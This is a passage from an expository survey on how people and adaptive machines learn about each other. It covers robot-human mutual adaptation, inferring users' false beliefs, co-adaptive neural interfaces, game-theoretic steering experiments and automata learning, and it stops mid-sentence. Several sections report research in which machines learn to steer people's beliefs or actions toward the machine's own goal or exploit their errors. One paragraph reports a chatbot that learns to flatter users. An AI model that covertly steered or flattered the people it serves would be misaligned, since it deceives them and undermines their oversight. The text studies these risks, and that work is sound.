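A robot can sometimes predict how a person will adapt without modelling the person's beliefs. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The robot works better facing the door, because its sensor can then detect the exit. A person who does not know this may prefer to turn the table the other way.

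Their *bounded-memory adaptation model* assumes that people decide from the last few steps rather than the whole history. At each step, the person either continues with his or her own plan or switches to the robot's, with probability α. Nikolaidis and colleagues call α the person's adaptability. The robot does not know α at first, so it starts with five equally likely values and updates their probabilities after each choice. If the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Apart from a small allowance for random actions, the estimates change like this:

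| Adaptability α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The robot keeps to the better plan while the person still seems likely to switch to it, and follows the person's plan once a switch looks unlikely. How long it keeps to its own plan depends on how much better that plan is.

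Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people who initially preferred the worse plan. They chose which way to turn the table and watched videos of the result. If they and the robot chose opposite directions, the table did not move. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% switched to the better plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to switch eventually, but people rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive robot (p = 0.048).

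If the model's memory is too short, the robot can misjudge whether a person is adapting. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model remembered only one step, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept changing direction at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. The robot had just been following the person's original plan, so when the person went back to that plan, the robot wrongly inferred that the person was adapting. The main experiment used a memory of three steps.

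Further experiments showed that a low α can result from a person's belief about the robot. Among 58 people who carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, 79% of those who had refused to switch in the first task refused again in the second. Some explained that the robot had given way last time and they expected it to do so again. These people would have a low α in the model, as would someone who is merely stubborn, although they were acting on a mental model of the robot.

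The bounded-memory model needs only a few observations of a new person, while the transformer needs recordings of many people learning. But the bounded-memory model can't help the robot decide what to explain. Someone who switches plans may still not know about the sensor, and may choose the worse plan again with another robot.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) extends the model to tasks where the person and the robot share control. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) allows the operator's behaviour to change over time and keeps a running estimate of it. This lets a robot respond to an operator who misunderstands it, though the estimate does not by itself identify the misunderstanding.

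### Requests that rest on a false belief

A request to an AI system may also make sense only in light of a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing software package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment that does not use it. If the agent does as asked, the error will remain.

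Ruan and colleagues describe the inference that the agent needs to make as

P(*b* | *o*, *g*, τ) ∝ P(τ | *o*, *g*, *b*) P(*b* | *o*, *g*)

where *b* is the user's belief, *o* is what the user has seen, *g* is the request and τ is the history of the interaction. A belief is more probable if it fits the user's situation and explains what the user has done so far. The formula describes the ideal, and the researchers did not require the language models to calculate it.

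They used a language model to write 390 test cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences, each with a false belief behind the request. In one condition, the tested model received only the user's observation and request and had to give a solution. In the other, it was also told to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in the solution. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the six models tested, marked every solution, including its own, against a checklist. The table shows the average scores out of 100 across the four subjects.

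| Model | Solution only | Told to infer beliefs | Told to infer beliefs, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5 | 11 | 28 |

The models therefore made better use of the same information when told to consider the user's beliefs. A general instruction to reason step by step did not have the same effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26 with it. Giving models the correct belief generally improved their solutions, while giving them a belief from a different case made the solutions worse. The history helped most, which makes sense because a single request often fits several beliefs.

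Ruan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for identifying the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each subject.

Every case in BASIS contains a false belief, so a model that questioned every request would never lose points for a false alarm. But real users are often right. When Ruan and colleagues had software experts examine 100 real coding sessions, the experts judged 53 of the users' instructions complete and correct. An agent that questioned all of these would waste a lot of time.

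The other 47 instructions were incomplete, wrong or both, and following any of them literally would not have finished the task. The experts linked 25 of them to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or assumptions. The agents followed 22 of the flawed instructions literally. In 16 cases they asked questions but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem, and they recognised the gap and acted on it in only nine (19.1%).

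### Keeping track of earlier beliefs

A user's beliefs can also change during a conversation, and the old ones may still matter. Suppose a customer thinks a restaurant takes same-day bookings, asks an assistant to invite friends for tonight, and then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The assistant should infer that the invitations depended on the old belief and may need changing.

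Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether language models can track such changes. They generated conversations in which a character's belief changed at a planned point, then asked what the character believed before and after the change, and when it happened. The test had 5,794 multiple-choice questions, including others about the characters' mental states. Six models answered between 35.7% and 63.3% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The models were much better at identifying a character's current belief than the previous one.

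The six models included small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Keeping an explicit record of beliefs may also help. The system in *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a history of each person's mental states and correctly answers 96.48% of 1,420 questions on DynToM, another test of changing beliefs. Neither result shows how well a system would use an earlier belief to repair a plan, as the restaurant example requires.

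### Teaching and steering

A machine that can predict how people learn can also lead them to believe something false. The robot arm taught people about its real behaviour because Tian and colleagues had put the correct model, θ\*, into its reward. If they had put in a false value, the same program would have taught people that value. If the arm in the earlier example moved only 0.1 cm after every gesture, instead of just the first, the operator's belief would fall from 1 to 0.55, 0.33 and then 0.21, well below the true value of 0.4.

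The robot may also learn to influence people without being rewarded for it. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but had not noticed that only one had enough room. The robot was rewarded for completing the task with little intervention, regardless of what the person wanted. It still pushed hard at the start, because changing the person's mind saved effort later. This was helpful only because the researchers assumed that the robot was right about the trays.

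Other researchers make influence the explicit aim. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), the robot plans with a model of how people react immediately and how they adapt over time. A self-driving car could then predict that its behaviour will turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one. Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, test whether language models can change the mental states of other characters over five connected scenes. The ten models scored on average 54.2% below people.

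One reply to the objection is that machines influence operators anyway, since everything a machine does is evidence about how it works. A designer who ignores this may accidentally reinforce a false belief, as the help in the landing game may have done. This is a good reason to model learning. But the danger remains, because a program that plans its influence will search for whatever works on the particular person, whereas accidental influence may push operators in any direction.

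Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as a machine pushing a person into situations where the person acts very badly, judged by their own goals. Applying this definition requires knowing the person's goals, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that behaviour does reveal them to an observer who also knows how the person's reasoning departs from perfect rationality. A machine that has learned an operator's typical errors is therefore better able both to help the operator and to exploit those errors.

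Designers can reduce the risk by letting the machine teach only facts that someone else can check, such as how far the arm moves. Preferences are much harder to check because they have no measured value to compare against. As with the charts of a chatbot's traits, a better way to find out whether the machine has misled operators is to turn off the help and test how well they predict the machine. Asking them is not enough, since the people in the robot arm study did not even notice that their own control had improved. But if the machine is also learning from the operator, its behaviour may change before the test is finished.

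## What happens when the operator and the machine both learn

Suppose a driver and a steering assistant share the work of turning a car, and a bend needs a total turn of 1. The driver supplies *h*, the assistant supplies *m*, and the error is *e* = 1 − *h* − *m*. After each attempt, the driver adds a fraction *a* of the error to *h*, and the assistant adds a fraction *b* of the same error to *m*. Neither allows for the other's correction, so the next error is

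*e*′ = 1 − (*h* + *ae*) − (*m* + *be*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*e*

If both start at zero, the first error is 1, and the next ones depend on *a* and *b*.

| Who learns | *a* | *b* | 1 − *a* − *b* | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the driver | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 … |
| Only the assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 … |
| Both, correcting the whole error | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 … |
| Both, correcting part of it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 … |

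An engineer who tested the assistant with a driver who never adapted would choose *b* = 1, which removes the error in one step. A researcher who studied drivers with a fixed assistant would likewise conclude that *a* = 1 is ideal. Both would be right about what they tested, but when the driver and the assistant both learn at these rates, they oscillate forever. If *a* + *b* is more than 2, the errors grow.

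The learning rates also determine how the steering is finally divided between the driver and the assistant. The driver's final share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, the error again shrinks to 40% each round, but the assistant does five-sixths of the steering in the end. A machine that learns quickly can remove the error before a slower operator has learned much.

When an operator and a machine both learn, researchers call the process co-adaptation. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, searched three databases for papers on co-adaptation published before January 2024 and reviewed roughly 80. Of these, 84% described adaptation on both sides. That figure doesn't apply to research on people and machines in general, because the reviewers had selected papers about two-way adaptation. They also recorded what kind of adaptation each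 paper was about, not whether anyone had measured it on both sides. Researchers who study AI advice usually treat the person as a static recipient of recommendations, according to Holstein and Satzger (2025) in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*.

### Interfaces that learn from their users

Some of the most careful work on operators and machines that both learn concerns brain-machine interfaces, which let people control a cursor or an artificial limb with brain signals. A program called a decoder translates the signals into commands. Users learn to produce signals that the decoder can translate, and many decoders also adjust to the user.

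Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, simulated a person and a machine as two linear learners with a shared measure of error. With some settings, the learners stalled or adapted out of step with each other. They converged quickly when the machine learned at a moderate rate, almost regardless of how the person learned. The researchers then had people control a cursor with distorted movements, and performance and ratings were again best when the machine learned at a moderate rate.

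In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) recorded muscle activity in the forearm instead of brain activity, which raises the same problem without surgery. Fourteen people tried to keep a cursor on a moving target in five-minute trials, while the decoder adapted either slowly or quickly. When it adapted quickly, they followed the target less accurately and improved less during a trial (p < 0.001). The estimated relation between what they saw and how they used their muscles also changed less (p < 0.001). Madduri suggests that the decoder changed too quickly for people to keep up.

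The thesis models the user and the decoder as each reducing the tracking error plus a penalty on their own effort. Without the penalties, the number that determines whether the error shrinks has the same form as 1 − *a* − *b*:

1 − 2*k*(α_E + α_D)

Here α_E and α_D are the learning rates of the user and the decoder, and *k* depends on the task. The penalties matter because, in the steering example, any *h* and *m* that add up to 1 remove the error, so accuracy alone does not determine how much the user and the decoder each contribute. In the experiment, changing the decoder's penalty changed how much effort users put in, but not how well they followed the target.

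A designer can therefore influence a person's effort through the machine alone. Sam Burden, one of the thesis supervisors, suggests in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that a rehabilitation interface could draw out muscle activity that a therapist would find hard to explain or request.

It is less clear whether a decoder should adapt once it works. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, co-adaptation cannot do better than an optimal fixed decoder with a user who learns it optimally. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that, under other assumptions, co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. These results may be compatible, because a designer rarely knows the optimal decoder in advance. In practice, a compromise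 may work best. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) reports that adaptive decoders can improve people's control, but some stability tends to help them learn.

### Working out who has learned

When performance improves, it can be hard to tell which side has changed. In the steering example, an analyst who sees only the error cannot distinguish a driver with *a* = 0.3 and an assistant with *b* = 0.3 from a pair with 0.1 and 0.5, because the error shrinks to 40% in both cases. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) points out that an interface that turns brain activity into speech may improve because the user controls the signals better, because the decoder has changed, or because the built-in language model has become better at guessing the next words.

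In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) argues that this problem affects the journal version of Madduri's study even though the researchers recorded the users' muscle activity. The researchers fitted a straight-line relation between the task (the positions and speeds of the target and cursor) and the muscle activity, and interpreted changes in that relation as changes in the user. But a new decoder also changes the situations the user encounters.

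For example, suppose a user always pushes hard when the cursor is far from the target and disproportionately gently when it is close. As the decoder improves, the cursor spends more time close to the target, and the fitted line becomes flatter. The user seems to have learned to push less but is still following the same rule. Waggoner's proof covers the opposite case, in which a user whose rule changes produces exactly the same fitted line as one whose rule does not.

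The objection applies more to claims about what users learned and how than to the claim that they learned something. Madduri's participants did the trials in two blocks with matching decoder conditions, and their errors were smaller in the second block. The decoder started afresh in each trial, so this improvement probably came from the users.

Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to separate the user's response from the effects of the situation. An analyst could do something similar in the steering example by showing the driver an error that is 0.1 too large while the assistant continues to use the true error. The driver then corrects by an extra 0.1*a*. This makes the next error smaller by the same amount, so the analyst can calculate *a*.

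### When the person and the machine have different goals

The driver and the assistant were at least trying to make the same turn. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, gave people and machines partly conflicting goals. They ran three experiments online, each with 20 different people. Participants moved a cursor from side to side to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, *h*, and on a number, *m*, which the machine chose and the participants could not see. It showed this cost (after a square root that made small differences easier to see):

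c_H = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

The machine had a different cost to reduce:

c_M = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The person's cost is lowest when *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both are zero. Neither side controls both numbers, so the outcome depends on how each responds to the other.

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers the cost:

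*m*′ = *m* − α(*m* − *h*)

The researchers tried seven values of α. At α = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, and the participants' best reply was also −0.2. This pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The participants' choices were close to −0.2. Since the machine did not move, this part of the experiment shows only that people could find the best reply to a fixed number.

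At α = 1, the machine immediately copied *h*. Substituting *m* = *h* into the person's cost gives 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader (here, the person) makes the best choice given how a follower (the machine) will respond. Participants' choices shifted towards 0.2 as α increased.

Chasnov and colleagues note that this shift would not have happened if people had also used gradient descent. Someone who treated *m* as fixed when deciding which way to move, as the driver does in the steering example, would still have ended up at −0.2. The participants had in effect learned how the machine responded, although they never saw what it did.

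In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it. It used the rule *m* = *L*_M*h* in one trial, added a small constant in the next, and compared the results:

*L*_H = (change in *h*) ÷ (change in *m*)

It then chose the rule that would minimise its own cost if people continued to respond this way:

new *L*_M = (1 − 2*L*_H) ÷ (1 − *L*_H)

The machine started with *L*_M = 1. In theory, people respond to this with *L*_H = −0.2, so the next rule has a slope of 1.4 ÷ 1.2 = 1.17. People then adapt to the new rule, so the machine has to make a new estimate. The predicted slopes go from 1 to 1.17, 1.26, 1.30 and eventually about 1.35.

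At that point, each side correctly predicts how the other responds, and its rule is the best one given that prediction. Economists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. Over ten rounds, the rules moved significantly towards it, but the participants' and the machine's actions did not. The change helped the participants but raised the machine's cost, so more accurate predictions of the other side do not necessarily lead to a better outcome.

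In the third experiment, the machine used a different learning rule. It tried two slightly different slopes, compared its cost in the two trials, and changed the slope in the direction that lowered the cost. This brought people to the machine's optimum.

In theory, the final slope is 5/11. If *m* = (5/11)*h*, the person's cost becomes about 0.40*h*² + 0.096, so the bar is shortest at *h* = 0. A participant who moves the cursor either way sees the bar grow and returns to zero, where the machine's cost is zero. This is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader chooses a rule for responding to the follower, rather than a single action, so that the follower's best choice suits the leader.

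After ten rounds, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, although its slope still differed from 5/11. The costs in this table follow from the two formulas.

| What the machine does | Equilibrium | *h*, *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | Nash | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | Stackelberg, led by the person | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
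| Learns how the person responds | Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tries out rules and keeps what lowers its cost | Reverse Stackelberg, led by the machine | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The third experiment began near the Stackelberg equilibrium, so participants ended up worse off than they started, even though they responded well to what they saw in each trial. They could have had an accurate mental model of how the bar would move without realising that the machine was choosing its next rule from their responses. To resist this, they would have needed a model of how the machine learned. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a machine could then reason one level higher.

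The experiments lasted only 10 to 14 minutes, and the researchers chose the participants' goal. Participants also had only one way to respond, whereas a real operator who disliked the outcome could complain or switch the machine off. So the result is evidence that a simple program can steer people, but weaker evidence that deployed systems already do so in this way.

A machine can use a similar experiment to help the operator. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave the participant and the machine the same cost, ½*h*² + ½*m*², but the machine could not observe it. Participants saw the cost as a circle and tried to keep the circle small.

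Suppose the machine's current estimate is *m* = 0.6. The machine first holds this value, and the person settles at *h* = 0. It then moves one unit for every unit the person moves, so *m* = *h* + 0.6. The circle is now smallest at *h* = −0.3, which brings *m* to 0.3. The machine uses 0.3 as its next estimate, and in theory the remaining error halves in each further round. In this version, tested with 80 people, the estimates converged to the right answer. They also did so with three groups of 20, in versions where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers.

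In Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, the machine also learned by varying its responses, but its goal conflicted with the person's. An operator who sees only that a machine adapts can't tell whether its goal conflicts with their own.

### How experience can confirm a false model

Drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered while driving. Operators' choices about when to use a machine can also keep them from seeing its limits. Suppose an operator uses a driving system only in dry weather, because supervising it in the rain is more work than driving. The system handles 99% of dry trips without a failure but only 80% of wet ones. The operator assumes it is equally reliable in all weather.

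After many dry trips, the operator believes that the system works on 99% of trips. The operator therefore has no reason to change the habit, and does not discover the failures in rain until something else changes, for example when the operator is too tired to drive home on a wet night.

Economists have a general description of such cases. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, set it out, drawing on work by Esponda and Pouzo. A learner is *misspecified* if none of the models it can consider matches reality. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a model θ and an action *a* support each other:

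1. Among the models the learner can consider, θ is the best fit to the results of *a*.
2. If θ were true, *a* would be the best action.

The fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every outcome its true probability:

D = Σ *Q*(*y* | *a*) ln [*Q*(*y* | *a*) ÷ *Q*_θ(*y* | *a*)]

*Q*(*y* | *a*) is the true probability of outcome *y* after action *a*, and *Q*_θ is the probability according to the model. For the operator who uses the system only when it is dry, θ is 99% and D is zero. The model is wrong only about trips the operator never makes with the system.

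If the operator began to use the system in all weather, and half the trips were wet, the operator would see the failures. But the operator's model has only one number for reliability, and the best-fitting value is the average, 89.5%. Using this value lowers D from 0.21 to 0.06, but no single number can bring D to zero. The operator would now trust the system too little in dry weather and too much in wet weather, and more trips would not correct this.

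Suppose the operator also thinks a system is worth using only if it works on at least 90% of trips. At 89.5%, the operator would stop using a system that works well on dry roads, and would get no more evidence about it.

The two errors need different remedies. An operator who has never used the system in the rain needs that experience, like the drivers who learned more from rare situations in the simulator. An operator who has already used it in all weather needs to learn, perhaps from a manual or an instructor, that reliability depends on the weather.

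A learner may keep switching between actions instead of settling on one. Esponda and Pouzo's broader concept, *Berk-Nash rationalizability*, also covers this case. An analyst starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes any that the learner could not justify with a belief learned from the remaining ones. Under certain assumptions about how beliefs and choices develop, any action the learner keeps taking in the long run must be among those left.

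Xu and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents rather than operators. Their main example is a chatbot that cannot distinguish a user's approval from the accuracy of its answer, so flattering the user can produce feedback that seems to justify more flattery. In tests on six model families, they found safe behaviour only within narrow ranges of rewards. They infer that developers should change what an agent can believe, as well as what they reward it for.

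The theory assumes that the environment does not change in response to the learner, so it does not directly cover an operator and a machine that both learn. In the rain example, if the driving system learned only from trips when the operator used it, it would get no practice in rain, and the operator's habit would help preserve the system's fault as well as the operator's false belief.

### Misreading a machine that is learning

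An operator who knows that a machine is learning still has to judge how much it has learned. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people clips of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One had to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards. The participants wrote 816 answers about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning.

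Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, examined these answers for misunderstandings and found three patterns:

- **Exploration looked like randomness.** Some people thought that a robot trying out actions had no goal or was not learning. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all".
- **Slow progress looked like luck or failure.** People overlooked gradual improvement, or thought that the robot had lost its knowledge when it made another mistake. One attributed a success to "an accidental movement".
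- **An unfinished strategy looked like a wrong priority.** For example, one person thought that the cleaning robot cared so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

The cleaning robot's learning algorithm helps to explain the confusion. The program stores a value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. After every step, it calculates the difference between the value it expected and what it found:

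δ = *r* + γ*Q*(next situation and action) − *Q*(current situation and action)

Here *r* is the reward, and γ again gives less weight to later rewards. When the robot first reaches the exit, only the value of the last step rises. On a later visit, the value of the step before it rises too, and the increases gradually spread back towards the start. The robot may therefore be learning while its route still looks aimless. In a simulation of the cleaning task, the values changed a lot in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect visibly more rewards.

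The analysis gives examples of each misreading but not how many people made it. Overall, people were not wrong. Their average estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they correctly rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the other robot as learning faster later. People may have expected any robot to improve from one clip to the next, but that would not explain how they could tell which was learning faster.

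A misreading matters more when the observer can intervene. A teacher who thinks an exploring robot is stuck may tell it to try something else, which changes the experience it learns from. If the robot then improves, the teacher may credit the advice for progress that was already under way. Hilpert and colleagues did not test this, because their participants could only watch.

*Grounding Insight* proposes showing people a signal called Insight, the average size of δ over the last five steps. A high value is meant to show the teacher that the robot is learning something even if it appears to be failing. In simulation, the signal tracked changes in the robot's values, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps people.

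The signal could also mislead teachers, because δ measures surprise rather than progress. A robot that received random rewards would keep showing a high signal after it had nothing left to learn. In the simulation, the signal was highest when the robot broke a vase, even late in training. A teacher would need to know whether the surprise came from continued learning, a rare event or a change in the task.

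## Relearning the state machines after a change

A surprise can also mean that the analyst's own models are out of date. The analyst then has to find a sequence of events that the models get wrong, decide whether the machine or the operator has changed, correct the model of whichever changed, and repeat the safety check. If the check fails, the design, display or training has to change too.

Suppose version 1 of a cruise control stops the car behind a standing vehicle. When that vehicle leaves, the car stays stopped until the driver presses "resume". Version 2 follows automatically if the vehicle leaves within three seconds, but waits for the driver after a longer stop. In both versions, the button does nothing while the car is moving or the road ahead is blocked.

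Suppose a recording shows that the vehicle ahead stops, then drives off two seconds later. The car follows it, and the driver brakes hard, apparently in surprise. The analyst's correction depends on what the two models predicted.

| Did the machine model predict the restart? | Did the operator model predict that the driver would expect it? | What the analyst should correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The machine model |
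| Yes | Yes | The operator model |
| No | Yes | Both models |
| Yes | No | Neither, because together they predicted this surprise |

A single recording can be misleading, because the driver may have braked for a pedestrian. The analyst can find out what the machine does by repeating the sequence on a test car, but finding out what drivers expect is harder.

### Learning a machine from its answers

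If the manufacturer publishes the new rules, the analyst can edit the machine model by hand. Otherwise, a program can build a state machine from the system's answers to chosen sequences of inputs, which is called automata learning. The classic algorithm, L*, comes from Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. It uses two kinds of question:

- A *membership query* asks whether a particular sequence belongs to a set. In the cruise control example, the set contains every sequence that leaves the car moving.
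- An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed state machine, the hypothesis, is correct. If it is not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a sequence that the hypothesis gets wrong.

For version 2, the program can use four inputs: the vehicle ahead stops, three seconds pass, the vehicle ahead leaves, and the driver presses "resume". It starts each sequence with a moving car.

1. The program tries each input alone. The car stands still only after "stops", so there must be at least two states, moving and standing.
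2. It tries each input after "stops". Only "leaves" gets the car moving again, so the hypothesis has two states, and the car always follows when the vehicle ahead leaves.
3. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "stops, three seconds pass, leaves". The hypothesis predicts that the car will move, but it stands still.
4. The program treats each beginning of the counterexample as a possible new state and tries every input after it. The results separate four states.

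| Inputs so far | Is the car moving? | Is it moving if the vehicle ahead then leaves? | Is it moving if the driver then presses "resume"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops | No | Yes | No |
| Stops, three seconds pass | No | No | No |
| Stops, three seconds pass, leaves | No | No | Yes |

No two rows have the same answers, so each needs its own state. The program finds where each arrow leads by running the same tests after one more input. The refined hypothesis is correct, and the membership queries cover 43 different sequences.

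Like the pilot's rule for altitude hold, the hypothesis in step 2 lacks a condition. More membership queries might have exposed the error, but they could never prove that no errors remained. This is because infinitely many state machines fit any finite set of answers, as a lecture page from the University of Warsaw explains.

With a real car, nobody can answer an equivalence query with certainty, so the program runs many test sequences instead. If version 2 also behaved differently after standing still for an hour, and no test lasted that long, the learned model would pass every test but still be wrong.

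### Reusing the old model

Learning a model from scratch can take several million inputs for a machine with 31 states and 22 possible inputs, according to *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024). Most updates leave much of a machine unchanged, so *adaptive* automata learning starts with the old version's model.

The algorithm in *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva, 2022) first removes states that no longer fit. The model of version 1 has three states: the one before any input, the one after "stops" and the one after "stops, leaves". In version 2, the car is moving after "stops, leaves", as it is before any input. The algorithm therefore deletes the third state, then looks for counterexamples. On randomly generated machines with small changes, it needed 25–30% fewer queries than the best earlier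 adaptive algorithm.

The deleted state still exists in version 2, because the car waits for the driver after a long stop. The program must rediscover it because the old route no longer leads there. Kruger and colleagues therefore match states by how they respond as well as by how the program reached them. If a new state has so far responded like an old one, the program runs the tests that distinguished the old state from others. In the example, one of these tests is pressing "resume".

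They tested their algorithm on altered models of six systems, with 30 runs for each alteration, and on the version histories of real software. The counts in the table cover all inputs, including those used to test hypotheses.

| Change | Inputs from scratch | Inputs with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow diverted (total for six models, 30 runs each) | 73.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Heavily altered copy placed before the original (same total) | 313.9 million | 141.1 million |
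| OpenSSL security software, version 0.9.8f (average) | 25,412 | 1,391 |
| All 17 OpenSSL updates (sum of the averages) | 141,311 | 19,817 |
| One update of Philips software (average) | 862 | 918 |

Using the old model reduced the number of inputs needed for every OpenSSL update but slightly increased it for one of the five Philips updates. With the heavily altered copy, the program sometimes matched the wrong states. A version of the program that accepted only exact matches needed 36.8 million inputs. Tavassoli, Damasceno and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavioral Model Learning for Software Product Lines*, found that efficiency also depended greatly on which variant of a product they learned first.

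A misleading old model slows learning, but it need not make the result wrong if the program uses it only to choose tests. Using it to skip tests is riskier. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, gave programs descriptions of which inputs cause errors in implementations of the TLS security protocol. With correct descriptions, the programs needed far fewer inputs. They then redirected four arrows in each description. A program that skipped every input marked as an error learned the wrong machine in 55.6% of runs, and one that also assumed all other inputs were error-free was wrong every time. After an update, an old model may contain this kind of mistake.

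Many adaptive algorithms also require notice of when the machine changed. The algorithm in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) does not, because it corrects its model when a new answer contradicts an old one. This would suit products that companies update silently, though the algorithm can detect a contradiction only if it tries an affected input sequence again.

### From a trace to a training item

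Once both versions are written as state machines, a computer can search for the shortest trace that separates them. No single input does, and the only sequence of two that does is "stops, leaves", after which the car stands still in version 1 and moves in version 2. Testers could also use this trace to find out which version a car is running. Identifying a version this way is called fingerprinting, and *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes how models learned so far can speed up learning new ones for fingerprinting.

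The analyst next checks whether a driver who knows only version 1 has full control of version 2, meaning that the driver always knows which commands are possible and expects every observation that can occur. After the vehicle ahead has stopped, the two sides compare like this:

| | Version 2 | Driver who knows version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible commands | Press "resume" | Press "resume" |
| Possible observations | Three seconds pass; vehicle ahead leaves and the car follows | Three seconds pass; vehicle ahead leaves and the car stays |

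The commands match, but full control fails because the driver's model doesn't include the car following by itself. A chime before the restart might give the driver time to react, but the formal check would still fail because the old mental model contains neither the chime nor the restart. Making the car wait for the driver again would pass the check but remove the new feature.

If the manufacturer keeps the feature, the trace can become a training item: "You stop behind a van, and it leaves after two seconds. What will your car do?" The car will follow without any action from the driver. But someone who practises only this case may conclude, as the program did in step 2, that the car always follows. So the training also needs the program's counterexample: "The van leaves after ten seconds. What will your car do now?"

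The manufacturer could also generate a complete new mental model to teach. Combéfis and colleagues do this with a learning algorithm that needs three possible answers about each sequence instead of two, because the mental model must contain some sequences, may contain others and cannot contain the rest. In the example, the model must contain the restart after a short stop. It may also contain a restart after a long stop, since full control allows a driver to expect an observation that never comes. It cannot contain a command that the car would not accept.

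This freedom is a reason not to teach only the smallest model. A model in which the car may either follow or stay stopped after any stop is simpler than the true rule and allows full control, but after a long stop, a driver who learned only this model would not know whether to press "resume" or wait.

### Teaching one part at a time

Operators of a large system cannot learn every rule before they start work. *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) divides a full-control mental model into smaller *learning units*. Each unit covers a few commands that an operator can use safely without knowing the rest.

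The units rely on the looser version of full control, which permits unknown commands. If *s* is the machine's state and *h* is the state in the operator's model, then after every trace that both can follow,

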